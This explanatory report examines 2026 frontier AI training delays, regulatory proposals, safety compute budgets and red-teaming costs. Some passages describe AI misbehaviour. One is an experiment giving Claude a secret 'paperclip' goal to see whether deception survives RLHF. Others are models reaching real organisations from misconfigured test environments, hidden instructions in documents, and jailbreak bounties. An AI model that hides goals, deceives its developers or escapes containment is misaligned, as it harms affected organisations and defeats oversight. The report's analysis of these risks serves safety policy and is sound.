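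On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model develops its basic abilities by learning from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January wasn't good enough.

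During the delay, Anthropic has been moving sensitive training to isolated computing clusters and replacing outside suppliers' software components with its own. It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved staff into safety work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports these measures, along with Amodei's admission that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the lost time.

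A six-week delay costs Anthropic about $390 million in sales if the new model would have added 5% to revenue. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Anthropic has also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research that aims to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt. Amodei calls the rule a small first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

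The wait probably sets Anthropic back very little. Its researchers can still use the previous model, so they only go without the new model's improvements for two weeks, and they lose nothing if the company would have spent that time testing the new model anyway. The rule is also difficult to check, because researchers can learn from the same experiment how to make a model both safer and more capable. Amodei says an embedded evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches points out that he doesn't say anyone is checking the 14 days or keeping a public log.

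### The launches that went ahead

Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on a coding index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", which Amodei wants to slow down.

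Google went ahead with these four launches knowing that OpenAI had stopped training in September and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The launches don't show that Google tested its models badly or sped up because its rivals had paused. It must have begun most of the work months before, and Amodei's announcement came after the last launch. OpenAI's stop lasted 11 days and OpenAI could end it at any time, so it was hardly the believable commitment that slows rivals in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

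The companies that paused also launched products. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei first called on the industry to slow down. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

The pauses therefore fell mostly on training and on a few models that worried the companies, while customers continued to get new models. Pausing training costs a company less revenue in the current quarter than pausing sales, but choosing it isn't necessarily hypocritical. It does more good if the greatest danger comes from models that are still in training or in use inside the company, as the Hugging Face incident suggests.

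### Sceptics and replies

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the six-week delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in its October prospectus. Among the risks to its business, the company disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible conduct.

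But the prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real, as Tech Trenches accepts, because a company faces serious legal trouble if it makes a false statement in one. It also shows that Anthropic made the decision before it could have known how the public would react to the essay.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45, according to ABC News. That added roughly $260 billion to the company's value, going by the IPO valuation. Tech Trenches concludes that investors didn't regard six weeks as a cost, but warns that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes. It isn't known how much of the rise was due to the essay.

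Anthropic's shareholders showed no sign of thinking the company had fallen behind. If investors don't mind a six-week delay, companies that say they can't wait that long have a weaker case.

The post also notes that Anthropic's warnings about AI in 2026 kept coming around the time of a launch or a financing event, although its author says he can't prove that anyone planned this. There were so many launches that year, as well as a stock market listing, that almost any date would have been close to one of these events.

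Amodei responds to the charge that six weeks is trivial by saying that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, six weeks could be half of a three-month lead. He also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which Tech Trenches calls the best argument against his own 14-day rule.

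Altman and Brockman of OpenAI similarly say they are making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies have comparable standards. In September Altman said that "pacing" didn't mean stopping, and that safety evaluations and monitoring were worth their considerable cost (Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*).

These replies are reasonable, but they concede the sceptics' main point. Both companies are asking for outside checks that didn't exist when they paused.

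### Binding everyone

Embedded evaluators could supply some of those checks, since an assessor inside a company can see whether a training run has started. METR had this kind of access at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. It estimated that capability was improving 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, and that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic's rivals and the government would want to know these estimates. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

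Amodei wants Congress to make evaluators compulsory. They are one of five principles he proposes for a federal law:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks before each new training run and before internal use, as well as before a commercial release, and would publicly report serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the regulator could block a release.
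- **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised voluntarily would become a legal requirement.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

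The proposed wait is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

A bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress was much weaker, according to Tech Trenches. Under the draft, which Politico reported on October 16, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the language on state laws. Amodei's essay may reflect a genuine change of mind, but it has no bill text or sponsor, so there is nothing yet to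 compare with the draft.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts they would have much force. He asks who would decide whether a risk report is good enough, and suspects that a company such as xAI or Meta could satisfy the requirement on paper. He adds that Anthropic itself already writes one safety framework to comply with California's law and another that it actually uses.

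Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from newcomers. Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups but not one trying to catch up with the leaders.

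OpenAI's proposal came on the same day as Amodei's. Altman and Brockman want limits on how far AI can surpass people. These limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. To cross the first, a developer would have to show that it can reliably monitor its model. The proposal extends the if-then promise of 2023 to the whole industry, so that a careful company wouldn't fall behind its competitors by keeping it.

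OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the correct pieces probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

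OpenAI has published its own progress on this measure, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

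That gap is serious because a company close to a limit could make its model more capable without changing its perplexity score. OpenAI says it would use other evaluations too, and the limits would probably have to rely heavily on them. Pachocki had called on November 22 for developers to agree on the measures and on what monitoring each threshold requires, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI hasn't proposed a number for any threshold or said who would enforce it.

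The White House accord of September 2026 already covers more companies than either proposal, since Google, Meta and xAI signed it along with OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip company Nvidia. Amodei says it advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary and, as Gan points out, doesn't limit speed.

Companies could try to agree on a limit, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. An agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to postpone their next models could look very much like such a restriction, and good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

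Business Today has reported, in headlines that appear alongside *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spent weeks discussing AI risks with each other, and that critics accuse them and xAI of slowing AI progress. Talks between rivals about how to test a model for dangerous abilities carry less legal risk than talks about when to launch it. But a company deciding whether to wait most needs to know its rivals' launch and training dates.

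Altman has said companies shouldn't wait for legislation or regulatory exemptions before strengthening their safeguards. They don't need to, because any company can pause alone, hire auditors or publish its test results without asking a competitor. But companies that wanted to pause jointly would face much less legal risk if a law imposed the same waiting period on all of them.

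## How large the safety budget is

A company can spend more on safety without its rivals' agreement. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company is spending more, because there is no agreed figure for what any frontier developer spends. People disagree about which work counts as safety, and the available figures are shares of computing power, numbers of staff or sums of money, which don't convert into one another.

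### Which work counts

Training a model to follow instructions is difficult to classify as safety spending, because it makes the model more useful to customers and may also make it safer. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which hired workers judge a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their judgements, and the developers use those predictions to train the model.

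In 2023 a Vox reporter sat in on a meeting at Anthropic about how much safety RLHF provides. Evan Hubinger, a research scientist, was building a version of Claude with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether the deception would survive RLHF. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, warned him that RLHF might remove it every time. Hubinger replied that if a team finds no lasting deception, the team may not have tried hard enough to create it.

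If Kaplan's guess is right, ordinary product training is some of the most valuable safety work a company does, and a budget figure that leaves it out greatly understates the company's safety spending. But counting RLHF as safety spending gives too much reassurance if it removes only clumsy deception.

Security raises the same problem. Anthropic's isolated computing clusters protect the public from anyone who might steal a model. But Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also plans to move more of its research into similar clusters to protect its "algorithmic secrets". A company with no interest in safety would also want to keep those secrets from competitors.

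Competition mainly threatens safety work that doesn't pay for itself, so the best definition of the safety budget for judging commercial pressure would count only that work. But nobody can work out that figure from a company's accounts, because it depends on what the company would have done otherwise.

### Anthropic's 6%

The most precise public figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20. That work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

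Anthropic gave a second figure, 12%, and news organisations disagree about its meaning. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that safety took about 12% of the computing used for AI-driven research. Infobae and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* give the same explanation. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* takes the 12% to be the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven research, rather than to safety. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* combines the two figures and reports that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring".

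The first reading is the most likely, since three outlets reached it separately. If AI-driven research gives 12% of its computing to safety and the average for all research is 6%, AI-driven research can't use more than half of the total, which someone could check. Describing the work as monitoring is probably a mistake, because alignment and interpretability research are different from watching a model in use.

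Anthropic calls its figures conservative and warns that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort. Some safety research takes a lot of people's time but few chips, while training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, so a low percentage of computing power spent on safety doesn't prove neglect.

A week is also a short sample. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing for research, 6 of them for safety. If a training run that uses 40 units ends and those chips stand idle, the safety share rises to 10%, although the company is doing the same safety work. Anthropic has since postponed its next big training run, so a higher figure for December wouldn't necessarily mean more safety research.

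### From chips to dollars

Six per cent of a company's research computing is a smaller share of its total computing, and that share depends on how much of the total goes to research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* collects estimates of the share of computing spending that goes to research and development: about three quarters at OpenAI in 2024 and half in 2025, and about 60% at Anthropic in 2025. If 6% of that research spending went to safety, safety would receive about 4.5% of OpenAI's total computing spending in 2024 and 3% in 2025, and about 3.6% of Anthropic's in 2025.

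Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that is about $350 million, or 4% of the total computing bill and 2% of revenue for those six months. This rough conversion assumes that the July week was typical and that a chip costs the same whatever it is used for. It leaves out salaries. It also leaves out the filters that screen customers' conversations, if those run on the computing that serves customers.

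Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make the calculation much easier. It describes the company's computing as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, serving customers and internal use. Safety isn't listed as a separate use, so its cost is spread among those four. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI spending, has divided the expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research and development, other computing, staff and everything else. Safety isn't a separate category there either, and Epoch AI couldn't isolate even the cost of staff for Anthropic.

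A delayed release doesn't appear in a safety budget, but it can cost as much as the research. Dario Amodei wrote in November that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If the model would have added 5% to revenue, the six-week postponement would cost about $390 million in lost sales, slightly more than half a year of safety computing. A company that spends little on safety research but waits for the results before launching may give up more money than one with a large research budget and a fixed launch date.

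### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In 2023 OpenAI promised safety work a much larger share of its computing than Anthropic reports. It pledged its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to find ways to control AI systems more capable than all of humanity.

The words "secured to date" make the promise smaller than it sounds, because they fix the amount at 20% of the computing OpenAI had in 2023, however much it bought later. Suppose a company had secured 100 units of computing and gave its safety team the promised 20 over four years, 5 units each year. If the company used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, the team's share would fall from 10% in the first year to 1.25% in the fourth, and would be less than 3% over the whole period. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's computing has grown very quickly,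 so the real share would also have fallen.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge. Its sources said the company turned down the team's requests for computing power. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and that others, including Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

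Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever until both resigned in May 2024, wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. This fits the sources' account, though Fortune doesn't say how much computing the team received. OpenAI had already refused the team's requests for computing, which weakens the defence that the four years had barely begun and the company still had time to provide most of the 20%.

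OpenAI's pledge had no yearly minimum and nobody outside the company to check it. It is unrelated to the extra computing that OpenAI's new monitoring needs, which is also about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

### Counting people

Headcounts are a better measure of safety research that needs few chips. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained, a loss of nearly half in a few months. This is one former employee's count of who stayed, and it doesn't show how many people OpenAI hired or moved into the work during the same period.

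By late 2026 companies were announcing moves in the opposite direction. Anthropic first transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. In November Amodei said that more than 100 others would follow, including some senior technical leaders. Mathur reports that the first group came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models for users). These teams make models more capable and serve customers, so the transfers have a commercial cost.

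Anthropic's revenue per employee implies a staff of a little over 5,000. A hundred people are about 2% of that, though a larger share of its engineers and researchers. Outsiders can infer from the transfers how much the safety effort grew, but not how large it was before. The transfers also include security work that protects the company's secrets as well.

OpenAI described its security sprint as a pause of a quarter of its production engineering projects. Projects differ in size, so that may not be a quarter of its engineers, and the engineers can return to their products when the sprint ends. Anthropic's figure is easier to follow up, because someone could count in a year how many of the hundred are still doing safety work.

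A company could also transfer people without giving them the chips they need. According to Fortune, this is what went wrong with the Superalignment team. An announcement would be much harder to inflate if it gave the number of staff, their share of research computing and how long both would last.

### Customers or research?

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking extra computing for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. The paper is a companion to his model of three racing companies, but it has a single company and a regulator that decides how the company divides its computing.

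At full speed, the model covers the same 18 months of progress as the racing model, with the same 75% chance of catastrophe, defined here as permanent loss of human control over AI. Capability research gets 50% of the computing power, safety research 5% and customers 45%. Total computing power doubles every six months, and the AI at the end does research ten times as fast as the AI at the start.

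Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces later danger. If s is the share of computing that goes to safety, the speed of learning, compared with full speed, is

y = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

The first half is learning that needs no dedicated computing, such as studying models already in use. The second half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. After t months at a constant share, safety knowledge is

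S = 0.086 × y × t

and the danger is multiplied by e^(−S). With 5% of computing, S reaches 1.55 after 18 months, which leaves about 21% of the danger there would be without any safety knowledge. With 14.8%, y is 1.36 and S reaches 2.11, which leaves about 12%.

The danger has two parts. One builds up each month that a model of a given capability exists, because someone may misuse it or it may act against its developers' intentions. The other comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. The chance of catastrophe per month, if none has happened yet, is therefore

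(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where h and k set the size of the two parts and both depend on how capable the AI is. Adding this up over the whole period gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

The regulator can take computing from customers, which gives them less service now, or from capability research, which delays the better models they would get later. Gan assumes that the value of the service grows with the square root of the computing behind it, so cutting the customers' share from 45% to 35.2% reduces the value they receive during the period by 1 − √(35.2/45), or 11.5%. He sets that loss as the limit for every policy in the table below.

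| Policy | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | None |
| Customers pay throughout | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | None |
| Customers pay early only | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% | None |
| Capability research pays throughout | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |

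Customers lose no more under the third policy than under the second, but the risk is another five and a half percentage points lower. Knowledge gained early protects against all later risks, and customers lose less from an early cut because the company has less computing power and weaker models at that stage. Adjusting the shares twelve times instead of once lowers the risk only a little further, to 51%.

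The last policy makes sense only under a particular assumption about how much of the computing customers would have after the period ends. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, so a unit of safety computing removes 25% more danger if it is taken from research than if it is taken from customers. But slower research also delays the handover of the company's research chips to customers. If customers could use all those chips at once, they would lose a lot from the delay, and the safety computing should come from their share. It should come from capability research if customers couldn't use any of the chips, because the delay would then matter little. The two choices are equally good when customers would have 63.5% of the computing after the period ends.

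The answer also depends on how much of the computing capability research already uses. If its share is above about 64%, extra safety computing should come from research, whatever customers could do with the chips later, because a small cut to a large share barely slows research. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this that extra safety computing should come from capability research. He acknowledges that the 73% includes free users and the company's own internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

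### How far to trust the model

The fall in risk depends heavily on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be. He sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and he says this choice makes safety research productive. If it is much less productive, the extra computing reduces risk less, and taking that computing from customers becomes the cheaper option in more cases. Slower progress then mostly prolongs the danger, and people learn little from the extra time.

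The starting risk matters less for the choice of source. If it is 25% instead of 75%, the best policy that draws on customers' service lowers it to about 14%, and the break-even point stays at 63.5%. The choice depends heavily on how Gan values that service, which he says he chose rather than estimated. If the value flattens out faster than the square root, the budget should come from research in both of his cases, and if it flattens out more slowly, it should come from customers' service.

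Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs people more than chips. In the model, if nine tenths of safety learning needed no dedicated computing, capability research should give up as many chips as customers could use. Extra chips for safety teams would then add little knowledge, while slower capability progress would still give researchers more time. A company that thinks its safety teams are short of ideas rather than chips therefore has a reason to slow down instead of moving more chips to those teams.

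The model's shares also need converting before they can be compared with Anthropic's 6%. Gan's full-speed company gives safety 5% of all its computing, which is about 9% of the computing it uses for safety and capability research together. Under the safer policy, in which customers pay throughout, that second share rises to about 23%. If Anthropic's July figure is typical, Anthropic gives safety a smaller share than Gan's full-speed company does and would need to raise it nearly fourfold to match the safer policy.

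### Proposals for a minimum share

A legal minimum would stop a company from cutting safety research to keep up with a less careful rival. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research and development budgets go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of computing for customers and for transparent safety research, and a monthly limit on risk. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's September post also discussed reserving computing for safety, or limiting how much of it AI research agents can use.

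A third is more than five times Anthropic's 6%. At that share, the company's spending on safety computing in the first half of 2026 would have been nearly $2 billion instead of about $350 million, by the rough conversion above. The comparison is loose because Bengio and colleagues mean whole budgets, including salaries, and "ethical use" could cover work that Anthropic didn't count.

Others would act only once the danger is clear. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that if slowing down becomes necessary, governments should first define when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Past that point, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This avoids choosing a percentage on little evidence. But a company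 would have to build up its safety research when it had the least time to do so, and Gan's results support spending early.

A regulator might not lose much by setting a fixed share of computing for safety before anyone knew how well safety research works. Gan tested 13 ways safety research could work. In the ten where it doesn't also advance capability, the best fixed split of computing came within 0.15 percentage points of the best split chosen with full knowledge, when customers' losses were limited to 11.5%. He compared only a limited set of fixed splits, so a more flexible policy could do better.

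The other three versions are more troublesome because in them safety research also makes models more capable. RLHF does this, and research into why a model makes mistakes may too. If customers can use all the freed chips, a choice made without knowing about this overlap could leave the risk 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would.

The overlap also makes a minimum easy to evade. Outsiders can detect large amounts of computing, and a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training models or serving users, but telling safety research from capability research is much harder. A company that had to reach 33% could relabel its instruction training as safety work and change nothing else. An embedded evaluator who can see the projects could challenge the label, but would need a definition of safety research to apply, so a law that set a minimum would also have to define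 the term.

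## What red teaming costs

Red teaming is easier to price than safety work as a whole because a few of its costs are public. Companies advertise the rewards they pay for finding certain faults, and an organiser of one large laboratory trial has disclosed what it cost. Most other figures are guesswork. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including those on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and found full costs for none of them. Organisations usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers (people hired online for short tasks) but not what they paid experts.

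### Staff and outside specialists

A company's own red team knows its systems and can start work before training ends. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's team imitates attacks on whole products as well as on the models inside them. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a document that the product opens, which a test of the model alone could miss.

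Salaries are probably the main expense, because good testers could earn a lot by building models instead. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with frontier developers for staff. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs".

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gives a rough idea of what a large permanent team costs. Its budget is about £66 million a year and it has more than 100 technical staff, which works out to at most about £660,000 for each of them. That is far more than a tester's salary because the budget also covers policy staff, operations and research. The equivalent American agency gets $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

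Contracted specialists, such as virologists or national security experts, know things that a company's employees don't. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, these specialists generally had few limits on time or computing, and some could use a version of the model without its safeguards. Two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, and some kept attacking the same weakness because it was easy to exploit. A company that hires hundreds of crowdworkers for short tasks may therefore pay many of them for the same finding.

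### Bounties

OpenAI and Anthropic offer bounties, or rewards, for finding universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions. In July 2026 OpenAI raised its reward for defeating its biology safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak and gives testers free access to a model.

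This labour is very cheap because a company pays only the people who succeed. In an earlier exercise, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*. The top reward was $15,000, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog, so one full award would have come to less than $5 per hour of work.

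Participants in a bounty program look only for the fault the company has chosen. If nobody earns the reward, the safeguards may be strong, or the reward may have been too small to attract the best attackers.

### Automated attacks and test environments

A company can also have one model write attacks on another, a third program judge the answers, and the attacking model try again. Feffer and colleagues found that the main limits on this kind of testing were the number of prompts and the computing needed for retraining. Its weakness is that if the judging program has learned to recognise only certain kinds of harmful answer, the same fault can go undetected through a million attacks.

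When a company tests whether a model can hack, it needs computers for the model to attack and a barrier that keeps it away from outside systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* suggests that containing increasingly autonomous models may now take substantial computing power, tighter infrastructure controls and slower training, but gives no cost figures.

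A fault in the barrier around a test can turn the test into a real attack, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's models also reached real organisations from misconfigured test environments. The incidents at the two companies increased the pressure on governments to regulate AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

A misconfigured environment may result from human error, which a larger budget can't rule out. But the sessions that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which should have been long enough for a person or a monitoring program to notice something. OpenAI's monitors flagged its DNS fault in September within 15 minutes. One wrong setting is weak evidence of under-investment, but the evidence is stronger if nobody checked the setting before the test or watched what the model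 did afterwards. Companies could help settle this by disclosing who inspected each environment and how long it took to discover the fault.

### Why human trials are expensive

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience used harmless materials to attempt tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One randomly assigned group could use only the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models without their safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no human guidance.

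Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the three core tasks. The trial found no significant benefit from AI on this main measure, although people with AI generally got further through the individual steps.

In METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), one of the organisers puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million. That is about $12,400 per participant, or $84 for each hour a participant spent in the laboratory. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus. Assuming these came to $20 an hour, they would account for less than a quarter of the total.

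The trial also needed a properly equipped laboratory and staff to run it. Two coordinators collected the samples so that the assessors wouldn't know which group each sample came from. An independent statistician assigned participants to the groups, and a separate committee judged who had attended enough sessions. Setting up and running the trial took four people more than a year.

Even so, the trial was too small. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, the researchers would have needed roughly 900 participants to raise that chance to 90%.

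The price isn't unusual for safety research, however. The organiser compares it with the cost of two benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for testing models): the Virology Capabilities Test, at an estimated $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench, at $2.9 million. A company can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but benchmarks often become too easy within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing another model with the same participants adds little. The organiser therefore considers a shortage of talented people, especially those who can manage the operation, a bigger obstacle than money.

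### A budget for one release

The following budget is an illustration, not an estimate of what any company spends. It uses published prices where possible and assumes everything else.

| Item | Assumed numbers | Published price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house red team | 20 people for 8 weeks at $20,000 a week each | | $3.2 million |
| Contracted specialists | 30 people for 80 hours at $250 an hour | | $0.6 million |
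| Outside evaluators | $500,000 of computing and staff support | No fee, as at METR | $0.5 million |
| Bounties | 2 winners | $50,000 each | $0.1 million |
| Automated attacks | 10 million attempts at 10 cents each | | $1.0 million |
| Isolated environments | 5 engineers for 8 weeks at $20,000 a week each, plus $700,000 of computing | | $1.5 million |
| Human trial | 1 trial for this release alone | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |
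| **Total** | | | **$8.8 million** |

If a new model would add 5% to Anthropic's revenue, each week of delay costs the company about $65 million in sales, or $9.3 million a day. The whole testing budget is slightly less than one day's lost sales. If every item cost three times as much, the total would still be less than three days' lost sales. For a minor update that would add only 1% to revenue, the budget equals nearly five days' lost sales.

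Another two weeks of work by the 25 employees in the table would cost $1 million in pay, while delaying the launch that long would lose $130 million in sales. An executive who looks at these figures would readily pay for twice as many testers to finish a week sooner, but would be much more reluctant to give the same testers another week.

A company saves little by skimping on supervision. One more engineer, whose only job was to check the isolated environments for eight weeks, would add $160,000 to the budget, or less than 2%.

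### Why time is scarcer than money

According to METR's account of the biology trial, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and the planned launch. Some tests can't be shortened with more staff or chips. Participants in the trial had to keep human cells alive while moving them to fresh containers three times in a row, and how long that took depended on how fast the cells grew.

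Delaying a launch for an eight-week trial would cost about $520 million in sales in the 5% case, over 270 times the price of the trial. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the researchers published their results six months after it ended. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, also warns that such studies can take months to plan and run.

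The organiser suggests running large trials about every six months instead of before each launch. Companies would still run benchmarks on every model, and the trials would show how well the benchmark scores predict what people can do. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result and the danger in the meantime is tolerable, which rules it out for models that anyone can download.

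A company can also save time by building safeguards before it knows whether it needs them. Recent classifiers for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers probably took teams of engineers months to develop, according to the organiser. If a company waits until a test reveals the danger, it has to choose between a long delay and launching without adequate protection.

Outside evaluators need enough access as well as enough time. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested an early version of GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* recounts that ARC said it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's risky capabilities. More time with the early version wouldn't have met either need. Short deadlines limited METR's later work on o3 and gpt-oss.

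Some testing starts only after launch. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and participants in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) began testing the model on September 16, 40 days later. They could help OpenAI improve its safeguards, but they couldn't influence the decision to launch. A company can also test before launch, as Anthropic did when it offered a bounty for breaking classifiers it hadn't yet deployed publicly (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

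### Who pays the tester

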